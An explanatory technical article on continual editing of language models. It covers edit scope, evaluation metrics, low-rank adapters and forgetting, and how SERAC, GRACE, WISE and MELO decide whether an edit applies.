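# Continual model editing with low-rank adapters and tests of whether an input falls within an edit's scope

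## Edits, their scope and low-rank adapters

Model editing changes what a trained language model outputs for one fact, or in one kind of situation, while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. People keep requesting such changes for as long as a model is in use, so researchers also study repeated editing, which they call sequential, continual or lifelong editing. Many systems for repeated editing freeze the weights of the original model (the base model) and put the changes into small trainable additions called low-rank adapters. These systems then need a scope test, a procedure that decides for each input whether a stored change applies.

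### Reasons for editing a deployed model

The most obvious reason to edit a model rather than retrain it is cost. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of LLaMA, an early language model from Meta, at 21 days on 2,048 A100 processors, more than $2.4 million and over 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Repeating that whenever a fact changes, such as when a head of government resigns, is impractical. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared successive snapshots of Wikidata, an open database of facts, from February to July 2024 and drew 506,035 question-answer pairs from the entries that were new or different. The five models tested failed on about 82% of them. That figure somewhat overstates how fast models become outdated, since many of the questions concern old and obscure facts,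 such as the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, that the models probably never learned.

A short round of fine-tuning, or further training, takes far less compute than retraining from scratch. But it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so the model loses some of what it had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this loss in sequential editing. The model can lose earlier edits, and its general abilities can decline, in severe cases to the point of collapse. The paper treats the second as worse, because a model that can no longer handle language is not worth editing further.

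Most of the research concerns factual edits, each of which consists of a question and the answer the model should now give. A behavioural edit changes how the model responds across a range of inputs. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave a small dialogue model an instruction of the form "topic: bananas, sentiment: negative". The model's replies expressed love for bananas before the edit and described them as too sweet afterwards. No single question or right answer defines such an edit. Some cases fall between the two types. When the rules for categorizing court documents change, each edit consists of one document and its corrected label, but the changed rule also covers documents that nobody has submitted yet.

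### Which inputs an edit should change

Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. Their example has the politicians of its day. A base model answers the question "Who is the UK prime minister?" with Theresa May, who has left office, and the edit supplies Boris Johnson. Write *f* for the base model, *f′* for the edited one, and *S(e)* for the scope of edit *e*. A successful edit then satisfies two conditions:

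- *f′(x) = y\*(x)* for every *x* inside *S(e)*, where *y\*(x)* is the right answer to *x* once the edit holds
- *f′(x) = f(x)* for every *x* outside *S(e)*

*MEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) uses the same two-case form but gives the edit's own answer as the output for inputs in scope. That is enough if the scope contains only the original question and its rewordings. For inputs out of scope, the edited model must give the base model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. An edit about the prime minister would violate this requirement if it also corrected the model's mistake about the capital of Australia.

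"Who leads the British government at the moment?" is a rewording and so in scope. "Where was Boris Johnson born?" is out of scope, although it shares a name with the edit. "Where was the UK prime minister born?" is harder to classify, because the edit doesn't mention birthplaces but changes the right answer from Eastbourne to New York. Researchers disagree about such questions. Mitchell and colleagues count logically entailed questions as in scope, including "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM". *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) requires only that an edit carry over to semantically similar inputs such as rephrasings. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, call a question in scope if it "pertains to" an edited fact, which doesn't settle whether the birthplace question counts.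 The section "How the systems are tested and why their scores disagree" covers the consequences for published scores.

Near the boundary of an edit's scope, an input's resemblance to the edit is a poor guide to whether the input is in scope. In one of the test sets that Mitchell and colleagues built, an edit changes the class of the warship USS Lawrence, and the model must not change its answer to a nearly identical question about USS Sumner. A true-or-false question about the Lawrence is in scope, even though its form is quite different from the edit's.

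The combined scope of many edits is the union of their individual scopes, and edits can conflict. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds the rule that the latest answer overrides earlier ones, which is needed for facts that change, such as who is prime minister.

### Three measures and four datasets

Reliability is the share of edited inputs for which the model gives the new answer. Generalization is the same measure for rewordings of those inputs. Locality is the share of out-of-scope inputs for which the edited model's answer still matches the base model's. In sequential editing, researchers compute all three after the last edit, so an early edit counts as successful only if it still holds after all the later ones.

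Reliability, generalization and locality are informative only in combination, because two of the three are easy to achieve together. A model that answers "Boris Johnson" to everything scores perfectly on reliability and generalization for that edit, and a lookup table that reacts only to the exact original string scores perfectly on reliability and locality. The metrics' names and formulas also vary between papers. Yu and colleagues, for instance, measure locality as accuracy on the base model's original test data rather than as agreement with its old answers.

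Four datasets recur:

- ZsRE consists of short factual questions with rewordings, which its users typically produce by translating a question into another language and back. Unrelated questions serve as the locality check.
- CounterFact, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, has 21,919 records, each asking the model to adopt a false statement. In a record that *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reproduces, the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux changes from French to English, while Michel Rocard must remain a native speaker of French.
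- SCOTUS, part of the legal benchmark *FairLex* (2022), contains US Supreme Court opinions sorted by issue area. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a classifier with 11 topics on cases up to 1982 and used 931 later cases, labelled under changed rules, as edits.
- WikiBigEdit is the Wikidata collection of Thede and colleagues, in eight consecutive time intervals. Besides rewordings and locality questions it has questions that combine two edited facts.

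The choice of locality questions can hide nearly all the damage an edit does. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on single facts. The model's accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but its success rate on CounterFact, which tests neighbouring subjects like Rocard, fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Questions drawn from all possible facts are rarely close enough to the edited fact to reveal side effects. *ELDER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds eight general tasks, from arithmetic word problems to summarization, because of a similar concern about locality.

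### The adapter formula

A layer of a language model multiplies an input vector *x* by a weight matrix *W* to give *h = Wx*. Fine-tuning replaces *W* with *W + ΔW*, where the change *ΔW* has as many entries as *W* itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, hypothesized that adapting a model needs only a change of low rank, meaning one that acts along few independent directions. They therefore wrote the change as a product of two thin matrices and froze *W*:

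*h = Wx + (α/r)BAx*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *A* is *r* by *k* and *B* is *d* by *r*. The matrix *A* reduces the input *x* to *r* numbers, where *r* is the adapter's rank, and *B* maps those numbers to the *d* outputs. Any part of *x* that *A* maps to zero has no effect on the adapter's output. The constant *α*, divided by *r*, scales this output, which removes most of the need for retuning when users try a different rank.

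Training starts with *B* at zero and *A* at random values. The product *BA* is then zero, so the model with its new adapter gives the same output as the base model. If *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to *h*, the gradient for *B* is *(α/r)g(Ax)ᵀ* and the gradient for *A* is *(α/r)Bᵀgxᵀ*. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. With a random *A*, the first step changes only *B*, and *A* starts to change at the second step.

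A low-rank adapter has far fewer parameters than the matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as a typical dimension and uses rank 8. A full 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while the adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions at rank 4 take up about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapters therefore make it practical to store many separate changes.

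Hu and colleagues point out that a user can add *BA* into *W* once, run the model at its old speed, and subtract *BA* again later. Editing with a scope test loses this advantage, because a merged adapter acts on every input. A system that switches adapters on for some questions and off for others has to keep them separate from *W*, which adds computation.

### How a second edit undoes the first

The simplest way to use an adapter for sequential editing is to train the same one on each edit as it arrives. A toy layer with two inputs and one output shows what goes wrong. In this example, the sign of the output determines the answer, and the base model's output is 0. The hidden state (the vector with which the layer represents an input) is *x₁* = (1, 0) for the question about the prime minister and *x₂* = (0.8, 0.6) for a later question about the chancellor. The questions are alike, so the vectors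 overlap, with a dot product of 0.8. The adapter must add +1 on *x₁* for the first edit and −1 on *x₂* for the second. For simplicity, *r* = *α* = 1, *B* is fixed at 1, and only *A* is trained, starting from (0, 0).

Training on the first edit moves *A* along *x₁* until it reaches (1, 0). The first question now gets +1, as it should. The second question gets 0.8 without anyone having asked for it. Training on the second edit alone then moves *A* along *x₂* until the output there is −1:

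*A* = (1, 0) − 1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.44, −1.08)

The second edit works. The first question now gets −0.44, which has the wrong sign, and the first edit is gone.

The adapter has enough capacity for both edits. The setting *A* = (1, −3) satisfies both exactly, and training on both together would find it. Training on the second edit alone doesn't favour this setting over others that satisfy only the second edit, because the loss doesn't include the first. The second edit would have left the first unchanged if *x₂* had been perpendicular to *x₁*.

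An unrelated input with hidden state (0, 1) should keep its output of 0. The two edits made in sequence change that output to −1.08, and the joint solution that retains both edits changes it to −3. Preventing forgetting therefore does not by itself protect locality, and in this example it makes locality worse. One remedy is to apply an adapter only to inputs within its edit's scope, and another is to restrict the directions in which later training may move the weights.

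### What plain LoRA does in practice

Yu and colleagues ran this simplest method, one ordinary LoRA adapter trained on a stream of edits, as a baseline in three settings from Hartvigsen and colleagues. The third setting, Hallucination, replaces false sentences in machine-written biographies with the corresponding ones from Wikipedia. Its score is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Li and colleagues ran plain LoRA on LLaMA2-7B for 1,000 edits from each of two datasets. The table compares both groups' results with the scores of the unedited models. In the first three rows, the unedited scores come from Hartvigsen and colleagues. The comparison looks fair because the two papers report identical results for several other methods.

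| Base model and edits | Score on the edits, before and after | Score elsewhere, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SCOTUS (accuracy) | 0.55 → 0.16 | 0.99 → 0.21 (older cases) |
| T5-Small, ZsRE (F1) | 0.31 → 0.26 | 0.72 → 0.33 (other questions) |
| GPT2-XL, Hallucination (perplexity) | 132.7 → 2187.6 | 15.98 → 2578.5 (web text) |
| LLaMA2-7B, ZsRE (%) | 0.25 → 10.70 | 32.1 → 5.9 (eight general tasks) |
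| LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact (%) | 0.40 → 10.16 | 32.1 → 0.6 (eight general tasks) |

In the first three rows, the edited model does worse on the edits than the unedited model. On LLaMA2-7B, about one ZsRE edit in ten is retained, and generalization is even lower, at 7.31%. On one of the general tasks, textual entailment with two possible labels, the model's score fell from 53.4% to 8.2% after the ZsRE edits. Guessing would score about 50%, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped producing valid labels.

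Wang and Li provide a nearly controlled test of how much of this failure is due to forgetting, again with LLaMA2-7B and ZsRE. When they trained plain LoRA on 30 edits at once and reset the model after each batch, reliability was 25.32%. After 1,000 edits in successive batches of ten, without resets, it was 0.35%. Training sequentially clearly does great harm. But 25% is strangely low for thirty short answers, since an adapter has ample room for them and had no earlier edits to forget. This suggests that the baseline was badly tuned, as does the gap between 0.35% and the 10.70% that Li and colleagues report for nominally the same method, model, dataset and number of edits. There is good evidence that plain sequential LoRA fails, but it is much less certain how badly it must fail.

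Thede and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 4 on WikiBigEdit, with ten passes over each time interval. It held up well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then declined to the level of the unedited model or below. Across the whole benchmark, it still beat the purpose-built editors they tried, including MEMIT, which writes facts directly into the weights, and WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory. The adapter probably did better here than in the other experiments because the batches were larger. Each interval mixes between 27,000 and 122,000 questions, so the adapter went through eight rounds of training instead of a hundred or more. Blending the adapter's weights with the earlier ones after every interval removed most of the decline. Batches this large are practical when edits can be saved up for weeks, but they are little help when a fact must be corrected the same day.

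In the same experiments, retrieval beat every method that changed weights. Thede and colleagues stored the edits as text and placed the two closest entries in the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the edits and 78.64% on reworded questions, and inference took at most twice as long. Although no weights changed, accuracy on rewordings of older edits slipped as the store grew, because the additional irrelevant entries made it harder to match a question to its edit.

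## SERAC, GRACE and WISE: three ways to decide whether an edit applies

Matching a question to its edit became harder as Thede and colleagues' store of edits grew, and the same problem arises in every system that leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Most of the scope tests in the adapter systems in later sections come from three earlier editors, none of which uses low-rank adapters. SERAC uses a classifier trained in advance to recognize in-scope inputs. GRACE measures how far a new input's hidden state is from those of the stored edits. WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a copy of one layer on the edits and measures how differently the copy and the original respond to an input.

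### SERAC: a trained classifier

Mitchell and colleagues designed SERAC as a wrapper around a base model that it never alters. It keeps the edits as a list of plain text and adds two smaller networks. The scope classifier *g* takes a stored edit *z* and a new input *x* and outputs the probability that *x* is within the scope of *z*. The counterfactual model *h* takes the same pair and answers *x* on the assumption that the edit is true. For each input, SERAC finds the stored edit *z\** with the highest probability and applies a simple rule:

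- if *g(z\*, x)* ≥ 0.5, the answer is *h(z\*, x)*
- otherwise, the answer is the base model's, *f(x)*

SERAC passes at most one edit to *h* for each input. This limits interference between edits, but it also prevents SERAC from combining two edits when a question depends on both.

Both networks need training before the first real edit arrives. The training set consists of example edits, each with an in-scope input *x⁺*, its right answer *y⁺*, and an out-of-scope input *x⁻*. Training the classifier minimizes the average of

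*−log g(z, x⁺) − log(1 − g(z, x⁻))*

which is large when an in-scope input gets a low probability or an out-of-scope input a high one. Training the counterfactual model, which happens separately, minimizes the average of

*−log p(y⁺ | z, x⁺)*

where *p* is the probability that *h* gives to the right answer. Since *h* sees only in-scope inputs in training, it is useless for anything else. On the difficult out-of-scope questions in one test, it was right 4.2% of the time. An input that the classifier wrongly lets through will therefore almost always get a wrong answer.

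Mitchell and colleagues tried two designs for the classifier. The faster one, Embed, converts the edit and the input separately into vectors and sets *g* to *exp(−d²)*, where *d* is the distance between them. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83, so Embed tests whether the input lies within a fixed radius of the edit, in a space trained for the purpose. The other design, Cross, processes the edit and the input together. It is slower, because every pair needs its own pass through the network, but it can compare details that a single vector tends to blur. On a fact-checking task, where edits are sentences of new evidence from Wikipedia, 24.7% of out-of-scope answers changed with Embed and 7.4% with Cross. Many of these sentences contain quantities, and a vector may not preserve the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths.

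The table shows results with ten edits at once. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on in-scope inputs, then the percentage of out-of-scope inputs whose answer changed. QA uses ZsRE questions and rewordings of them. QA-hard adds entailed questions and closely related out-of-scope ones, like those about the two warships. The lookup method stores the average hidden state of each edited question and returns the stored answer for any input within a fixed distance. "Retrieve and prompt" keeps SERAC's classifier but puts the retrieved edit in the base model's prompt, and the base model produces the answer. MEND uses a trained network to turn an edit's gradient into a weight change.

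| Task and base model | SERAC | Lookup | Retrieve and prompt | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA, T5-large | 98.6 / 0.9 | 94.4 / 5.1 | 48.7 / 3.0 | 82.3 / 18.7 |
| QA-hard, T5-large | 91.3 / 2.8 | 51.5 / 13.2 | 27.8 / 2.7 | 47.8 / 25.5 |
| Fact-checking, BERT-base | 87.7 / 5.1 | 56.5 / 1.0 | 62.7 / 1.0 | 59.8 / 2.1 |

On simple rewordings, lookup does nearly as well as SERAC and needs no training. On QA-hard it falls far behind, partly because it can only repeat the stored answer, while the right answer to an entailed true-or-false question is "true" or "false". The second number is a better comparison of the scope tests themselves. Plain distance between hidden states wrongly treated several times as many closely related questions as in scope as the trained classifier did.

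"Retrieve and prompt" did poorly in Mitchell and colleagues' tests, whereas Thede and colleagues got their best scores by putting edits in the prompt. The difference is probably due to the base model. Mitchell and colleagues used a T5 model fine-tuned to answer questions from memory, and this training did little to make it use a sentence placed before the question. Newer models are much better at using such sentences, so the case for a separate counterfactual model is weaker with them.

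Most of SERAC's remaining errors come from the scope test. On QA-hard, the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of the difficult in-scope questions correctly, but the classifier recognized only 85.5% of them as in scope. It correctly rejected 96.7% of the difficult out-of-scope questions. In fact-checking, the classifier was worse at rejecting out-of-scope inputs and accepted 29.4% of the closely related out-of-scope claims. Whether a trained classifier accepts too much or too little thus depends on the task and the training pairs. The tests also omit some of the hardest cases. Mitchell and colleagues chose closely related questions from the 100 nearest neighbours of each edit, but discarded the nearest 50 because some might have been rewordings.

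#### Changing a chatbot's sentiment

SERAC's edits are text, so they do not have to be questions with answers. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with the behavioural task that the banana example comes from. They collected 15,989 topics and had a 3-billion-parameter dialogue model write ten positive and ten negative replies about each. A separate classifier labelled the sentiment of the replies. Training raised the probability of replies with the requested sentiment and lowered the probability of the others.

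The score for this task has two parts. Let *a* be the edited model's average log-probability per token on prewritten replies with the requested sentiment, *b* the same average on replies with the opposite sentiment, and *a₀* the base model's value of *a*. The score is

*σ(a − b) × min(1, exp(a − a₀))*

where *σ* is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is high if the model prefers the requested sentiment, and the second falls if the model drifts off the topic. SERAC scored 0.991 and left replies on other topics unchanged. MEND and two other methods scored between 0.494 and 0.506, which is about what a model with no preference would get.

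This is good evidence that a stored instruction can change behaviour across many wordings of a question. It is weaker evidence about scope, because the out-of-scope prompts all concerned other topics. The experiment didn't test, for example, whether an edit about bananas also affects replies about banana bread. The score also measures preferences among prewritten replies, much like those used in training, rather than the sentiment of what the model writes. In the published samples, most replies about vaccines, a topic absent from the training data, were hostile before an edit requesting a positive view, and most were favourable afterwards. One of the later replies, however, called vaccines a good thing and continued "i don't agree with them, but i understand why they exist".

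#### What SERAC costs

SERAC's list grows by about 3 kilobytes per edit, and the classifier compares each input with the whole list. Adding edits one at a time or all at once gives the same result, because SERAC only appends them to the list. Accuracy hardly declined up to 75 edits, the largest number tested, which is small by later standards.

In the QA experiment, in-scope questions took 31 milliseconds, against 87 for the unwrapped base model, because the much smaller T5-small answered them. But every in-scope answer then depends on the small model's abilities, however capable the base model is. Adapter systems avoid this problem by having the base model itself answer, with an adapter switched on.

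### GRACE: distance to stored hidden states

Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that the example edits SERAC needs are often unavailable, and built GRACE to work from the incoming edits alone. To test a trained classifier under the same restriction, they included Defer, a simplified version of SERAC whose classifier learns only from the stream of edits. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, Defer scored 0.31 on the edits and 0.72 on other questions, the same as the unedited T5 model. This result can't be attributed to the classifier alone, because Defer also replaces SERAC's counterfactual model with a single layer. Wang and colleagues also use Defer as a baseline, so its low scores in their comparison are not evidence about SERAC as Mitchell and colleagues built it.

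#### Keys, values and radii

GRACE acts at one layer of the base model and keeps a store of entries there. Each entry has a key *Kᵢ*, which is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model got an edited question wrong. It also has a value *Vᵢ*, a vector that can replace the layer's output, and a radius *εᵢ*. When a new input arrives, GRACE takes the hidden state *q* entering the layer as the query and finds the nearest key:

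- if the distance from *q* to the nearest key is less than that key's radius, the layer outputs the key's value
- otherwise, the layer outputs what it would have output without GRACE

A language model has a hidden state for each token, so using GRACE also requires choosing a token position. In GPT-type models, GRACE compares the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and replaces the output only at that token.

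To make an edit, GRACE first measures the distance *d* from the new query to the nearest key. Let *ε₀* be the radius that new entries start with. There are three cases:

- If *d* is greater than *εᵢ + ε₀*, or the store is empty, GRACE adds an entry with the query as its key and *ε₀* as its radius.
- If *d* is smaller and the nearest entry has the same answer as the new edit, GRACE expands that entry's radius by *ε₀*, which is always enough to cover the query.
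- If *d* is smaller and the answers differ, GRACE splits the space between them. It adds a new entry and gives both the old entry and the new one a radius of *d/2*.

GRACE trains a new value by gradient descent, typically for 100 steps, until the model produces the requested answer. Nothing else changes, and *ε₀* is the only setting specific to the method.

#### A lookup with numbers

In the toy layer from the previous section, the question about the prime minister has the hidden state *x₁* = (1, 0), and the question about the chancellor has *x₂* = (0.8, 0.6). Let *ε₀* be 0.5, the value Hartvigsen and colleagues used for ZsRE. The store is empty when the first edit arrives, so GRACE adds an entry at (1, 0) with radius 0.5.

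For the second edit, the distance to the existing key is

*d* = √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.632

This distance is less than the sum of the two radii, 0.5 + 0.5, and the answers differ, so GRACE splits. It now has two entries, at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), each with a radius of 0.316.

Suppose a user then asks "Who leads the British government at the moment?" and the hidden state is (0.9, 0.2). The nearest key is the prime minister's, at a distance of 0.224, which is within the radius, so the edit applies. Another rewording has the hidden state (1, −0.4), at a distance of 0.4 from the same key. This is outside the radius, so the base model gives its outdated answer. Before the chancellor edit, the radius of 0.5 would have covered this rewording. The unrelated input at (0, 1) is 0.894 from its nearest key, so its output stays at 0, whereas the single shared adapter changed it.

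If someone reports the missed rewording as an error, it becomes a third edit. Its distance of 0.4 is less than 0.316 + 0.5 and its answer matches, so the prime minister's radius expands to 0.816. The region now contains the chancellor's key. The chancellor question still gets its own answer because GRACE always uses the nearest key, but the two regions that the split separated now overlap.

#### Results and typical errors

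Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE in the three settings where plain LoRA later failed badly. The table gives the scores after all edits, with the unedited model's scores in brackets.

| Base model and edits | Score on the edits | Score elsewhere | Entries stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, ZsRE (F1) | 0.96 (0.31) | 0.69 (0.72) | 137 for 1,000 edits |
| BERT, SCOTUS (accuracy) | 0.82 (0.55) | 0.81 (0.99) | 252 for 381 edits |
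| GPT2-XL, Hallucination (perplexity) | 7.14 (132.7) | 15.84 (15.98) | 1,341 for 1,392 edits |

GRACE needs few entries when many edits share an answer. The ZsRE stream consisted of 200 questions, each in five wordings, so GRACE's high score on the edits partly reflects rewordings that were themselves edits. In the Hallucination setting, each answer was a different sentence, and nearly every edit needed its own entry.

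In the SCOTUS row, GRACE's score on older cases falls from 0.99 to 0.81. Because GRACE changes no weights, this drop can only come from documents that landed inside the radius of a stored edit. Court opinions are long and similar to one another, and the starting radius of 1.0 was apparently too large for them.

A separate experiment tested rewordings that had not been used as edits. Larger starting radii covered more of them but interfered more with the model's original abilities. Some of the middle layers worked better than early or late ones. With a starting radius of 0.1, about 60% of the unseen rewordings eventually fell within some entry's radius, but this took 547 entries for 1,000 inputs. When a rewording did fall within a radius, the model usually gave the right answer.

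A correct answer in ZsRE does not always show good scoping. One published GRACE entry covers five questions about the design of the Queen Victoria Building, including "Who was Queen Victoria Building designed by?" and "Who was the Queen Victoria Building designed for?" The stored answer to both is George McRae, the architect. The dataset treats the second question as a rewording of the first, so GRACE gets credit for a match that a careful scope test would reject.

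On newer models the usual failure is the opposite, and later re-runs found almost no generalization (see "How the systems are tested and why their scores disagree"). Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. First, repeated splits shrink the radii roughly exponentially, so rewordings fall outside them. Second, in models that generate text from left to right, the last token's hidden state summarizes a question's meaning poorly, whereas T5's encoder is better suited to this. Starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all gave similarly low generalization.

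Shrinking radii can't explain the whole problem, because generalization on LLaMA-2-7B was only 0.36 after a single edit, when no split could have occurred. The unedited model's accuracy is also 0.36, so the rewordings were probably missing the entry. After more edits, generalization fell below 0.36. Misses alone would have kept it near that level, because they return the base model's answers, so some rewordings were probably matching the wrong entries. One later response is to match by angle instead of distance, as the section "HoReN and LadderEdit: finding and storing 50,000 edits" describes.

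#### What an entry stores

For the T5 layer, a GRACE entry stores a 1,024-number key, a 512-number value and a radius. That makes 1,537 numbers, one more than a rank-1 adapter on the same matrix would need. GRACE gives every input that matches the entry the same vector at that position, but an adapter's output *BAx* still varies with the input, so the adapter can more easily produce different answers to related questions.

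GRACE's lookup made inference 1.32 times slower on average, and this factor stayed the same as the store grew to about 4,500 entries. Users can inspect and delete individual entries. But GRACE does not update other facts that follow from an edit. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example that changing the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID does not change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

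### WISE: how strongly an input activates the changes

WISE puts all the edits into a trainable copy of one weight matrix. Wang and colleagues chose the second matrix of a feed-forward block, one of the two main components of a transformer layer, and in LLaMA-2-7B they used layer 27 of 32. The copy *W′* starts out equal to the original *W*, and editing changes only *W′*. To decide which of them to use for an input *x* to this matrix, WISE computes

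*m(x) = ‖(W′ − W)x‖*

In WISE, *m(x)* is the size of the difference between the copy's output, *W′x*, and the original's, *Wx*. The layer uses *W′x* if *m(x)* is greater than a threshold *τ*, and *Wx* otherwise. The threshold is the smallest value of *m* that WISE recorded for any edit during training. The same measure would work for a low-rank adapter, whose contribution has the size *(α/r)‖BAx‖*.

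#### The margin loss

Training on the edits alone does not guarantee that *m* is small for unrelated inputs. In the toy layer, the adapter that satisfied both edits has an output of size 1 on the edited questions and size 3 on the unrelated input. A threshold based on the edits would therefore let the unrelated input through.

WISE prevents this with an additional loss. For an edited input *x⁺* and an irrelevant one *x⁻*, it is

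*max(0, m(x⁻) − 5) + max(0, 20 − m(x⁺)) + max(0, 10 − (m(x⁺) − m(x⁻)))*

The first term penalizes irrelevant inputs whose measure is above 5, the second penalizes edits whose measure is below 20, and the third penalizes a gap of less than 10 between them. If *m(x⁺)* is 18 and *m(x⁻)* is 9, the terms are 4, 2 and 1, for a loss of 7. Once the first two terms reach zero, the gap is at least 15, so the third term only affects training before that point. The toy layer has too few dimensions to satisfy these conditions along with both edits, but the real matrix takes 11,008 inputs and so has far more dimensions available.

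WISE needs no classifier trained in advance, but it does need irrelevant text during editing. Its test also depends on the margin loss. Without that loss, locality on LLaMA-2-7B was 0.93 after one edit and 0.72 after 1,000, compared with 1.00 in both cases with it. But reliability after 1,000 edits was higher without the loss, at 0.84 compared with 0.77. Making edits easier to recognize apparently makes the copy less able to learn their answers.

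#### Splitting edits among parts of the copy

Many edits share the copy *W′*, so later ones can overwrite earlier ones, as in a shared adapter. WISE reduces this by dividing the edits into groups, two in the main setup. Each group has its own version of *W′* and a random mask that allows only 20% of the weights to change. Two such masks overlap on about 4% of the weights (0.2 × 0.2).

WISE then merges the versions with Ties-Merge, which discards the smallest changes, picks the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. In a test with 100 edits, Ties-Merge gave a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for a plain weighted average. With five groups and 1,000 edits, reliability was 0.73 when the masks partly overlapped and 0.64 when they were fully separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors for the merge, though they don't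 test this explanation directly.

#### Results and typical errors

On LLaMA-2-7B and ZsRE, WISE's reliability fell from 0.98 after one edit to 0.77 after 1,000, and its generalization fell from 0.92 to 0.72, while locality stayed at 1.00. In the Hallucination setting, its perplexity on the corrected sentences after 600 edits was 3.12, against 9.34 for GRACE, which relies on one replaced vector to guide an entire sentence.

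The scope test is probably not the main cause of the lower reliability. The published failures include "Wime Kaurismäki" where the edit asked for "Aki Kaurismäki", and "Dutchian" where it asked for "Persian". Wang and colleagues report that partly wrong answers like the first make up a large share of the failures. Such answers suggest that the input reached the edited copy, but the copy had not stored the answer precisely.

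The perfect locality is less reassuring than it looks, because the out-of-scope questions bear little resemblance to ZsRE edits. They came from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, such as "who gets the golden boot if there is a tie". The threshold is also the minimum over all edits so far, so a new edit can lower it but never raise it, and one weakly activated edit lowers it for every input. The test should therefore tend to let too much through, especially questions close to an edit, which the experiments don't include.

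#### One copy or several

After merging, WISE's test shows only whether some edit applies, whereas SERAC and GRACE also identify which one. The merged version of WISE stays the same size however many edits it receives, adding 0.64% to the model's parameters and about 3% to its running time, but its accuracy falls as edits accumulate. Users can discard the whole copy to restore the base model, but no edit has a separate entry that they could delete to withdraw it.

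A second version, WISE-Retrieve, keeps several copies and uses the one with the largest *m(x)*. Its memory use grows, and after 3,000 edits it was about 7% slower and picked the right copy about 60% of the time. The average of reliability, generalization and locality was then 0.73, against 0.82 when Wang and colleagues supplied the right copy. ZsRE questions resemble one another, so several copies may respond strongly to the same question. Replaying earlier edits while training each new copy, and penalizing the copy for responding to them, raised the share of correct choices to nearly 88%.

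*MEMOIR* (2025) again identifies individual edits, and still uses activations to do so. It adds a memory and uses a sparse, input-dependent mask to confine each edit to a distinct subset of the memory's weights. For a new input, it compares the sparse activation pattern with those stored during editing.

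## MELO: clusters of stored edits that switch adapter blocks on

MELO is the first of the systems covered here to combine low-rank adapters with a scope test. Yu and colleagues released it in December 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference in March 2024. Like GRACE, MELO uses stored hidden states to determine whether an edit applies, but it then switches on part of an adapter instead of inserting a fixed vector. On their code page, Yu and colleagues write that few earlier studies had used LoRA for continual editing, because of forgetting and poor locality. MELO addresses forgetting with slices of the adapter that do not overlap, and poor locality with an index of past edits.

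### One slice of the adapter for each batch

The adapter's change to a weight matrix is the product *BA*, where *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows. This product is a sum of *r* separate terms, each made from one column of *B* and the corresponding row of *A*. Any group of these terms is itself a working adapter of lower rank. MELO gives each batch of edits its own group. If every batch gets *p* terms, then batch *t* uses the set of positions

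*S = {(t − 1)p + 1, …, tp}*

and the layer computes

*h = Wx + B[:, S] A[S, :] x*

where *B[:, S]* means the columns of *B* in *S*, and *A[S, :]* means the rows of *A* in *S*. (The constant that scales the adapter's output is left out here.) With *p* = 2, the third batch trains columns 5 and 6 of *B* and rows 5 and 6 of *A*.

The other columns and rows are not used to compute *h* for this batch, so their gradients are zero and training does not change them. A later batch cannot overwrite an earlier one because the two share no weights. However, the total rank grows with the number of batches, so 100 batches need an adapter of rank 100*p*.

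In the toy layer from the first section, the prime minister question has the hidden state (1, 0) and needs an output of +1, while the chancellor question has (0.8, 0.6) and needs −1. Training one shared adapter on the second edit ruined the first edit. With a separate slice for each edit, the first edit again produces *A₁* = (1, 0). The second slice starts from zero and ends at *A₂* = (−0.8, −0.6), which gives −1 on the chancellor question. The first slice still gives +1 on the prime minister question.

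This works only if the layer uses one slice at a time. If both were active, their outputs would add up to 0.2 on the prime minister question and −0.2 on the chancellor question, far short of either edit's target. Using the second slice alone on the prime minister question would give −0.8, which has the wrong sign. Separate slices protect the edits from each batch, but the right answer depends on choosing the right slice.

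Edits in the same batch still share a slice, but training on them together can find weights that satisfy them all.

### Clusters and their three rules

MELO's index, which Yu and colleagues call an inner vector database, stores a key for each edit and records which slice was trained on the edit's batch. As Li and colleagues note, MELO follows GRACE in using the hidden state of the input's last token as the key. The layer that supplies the keys is chosen separately from the matrices that receive adapters. If that layer comes before the first adapter, later edits cannot change the keys, because all the weights up to that point are frozen.

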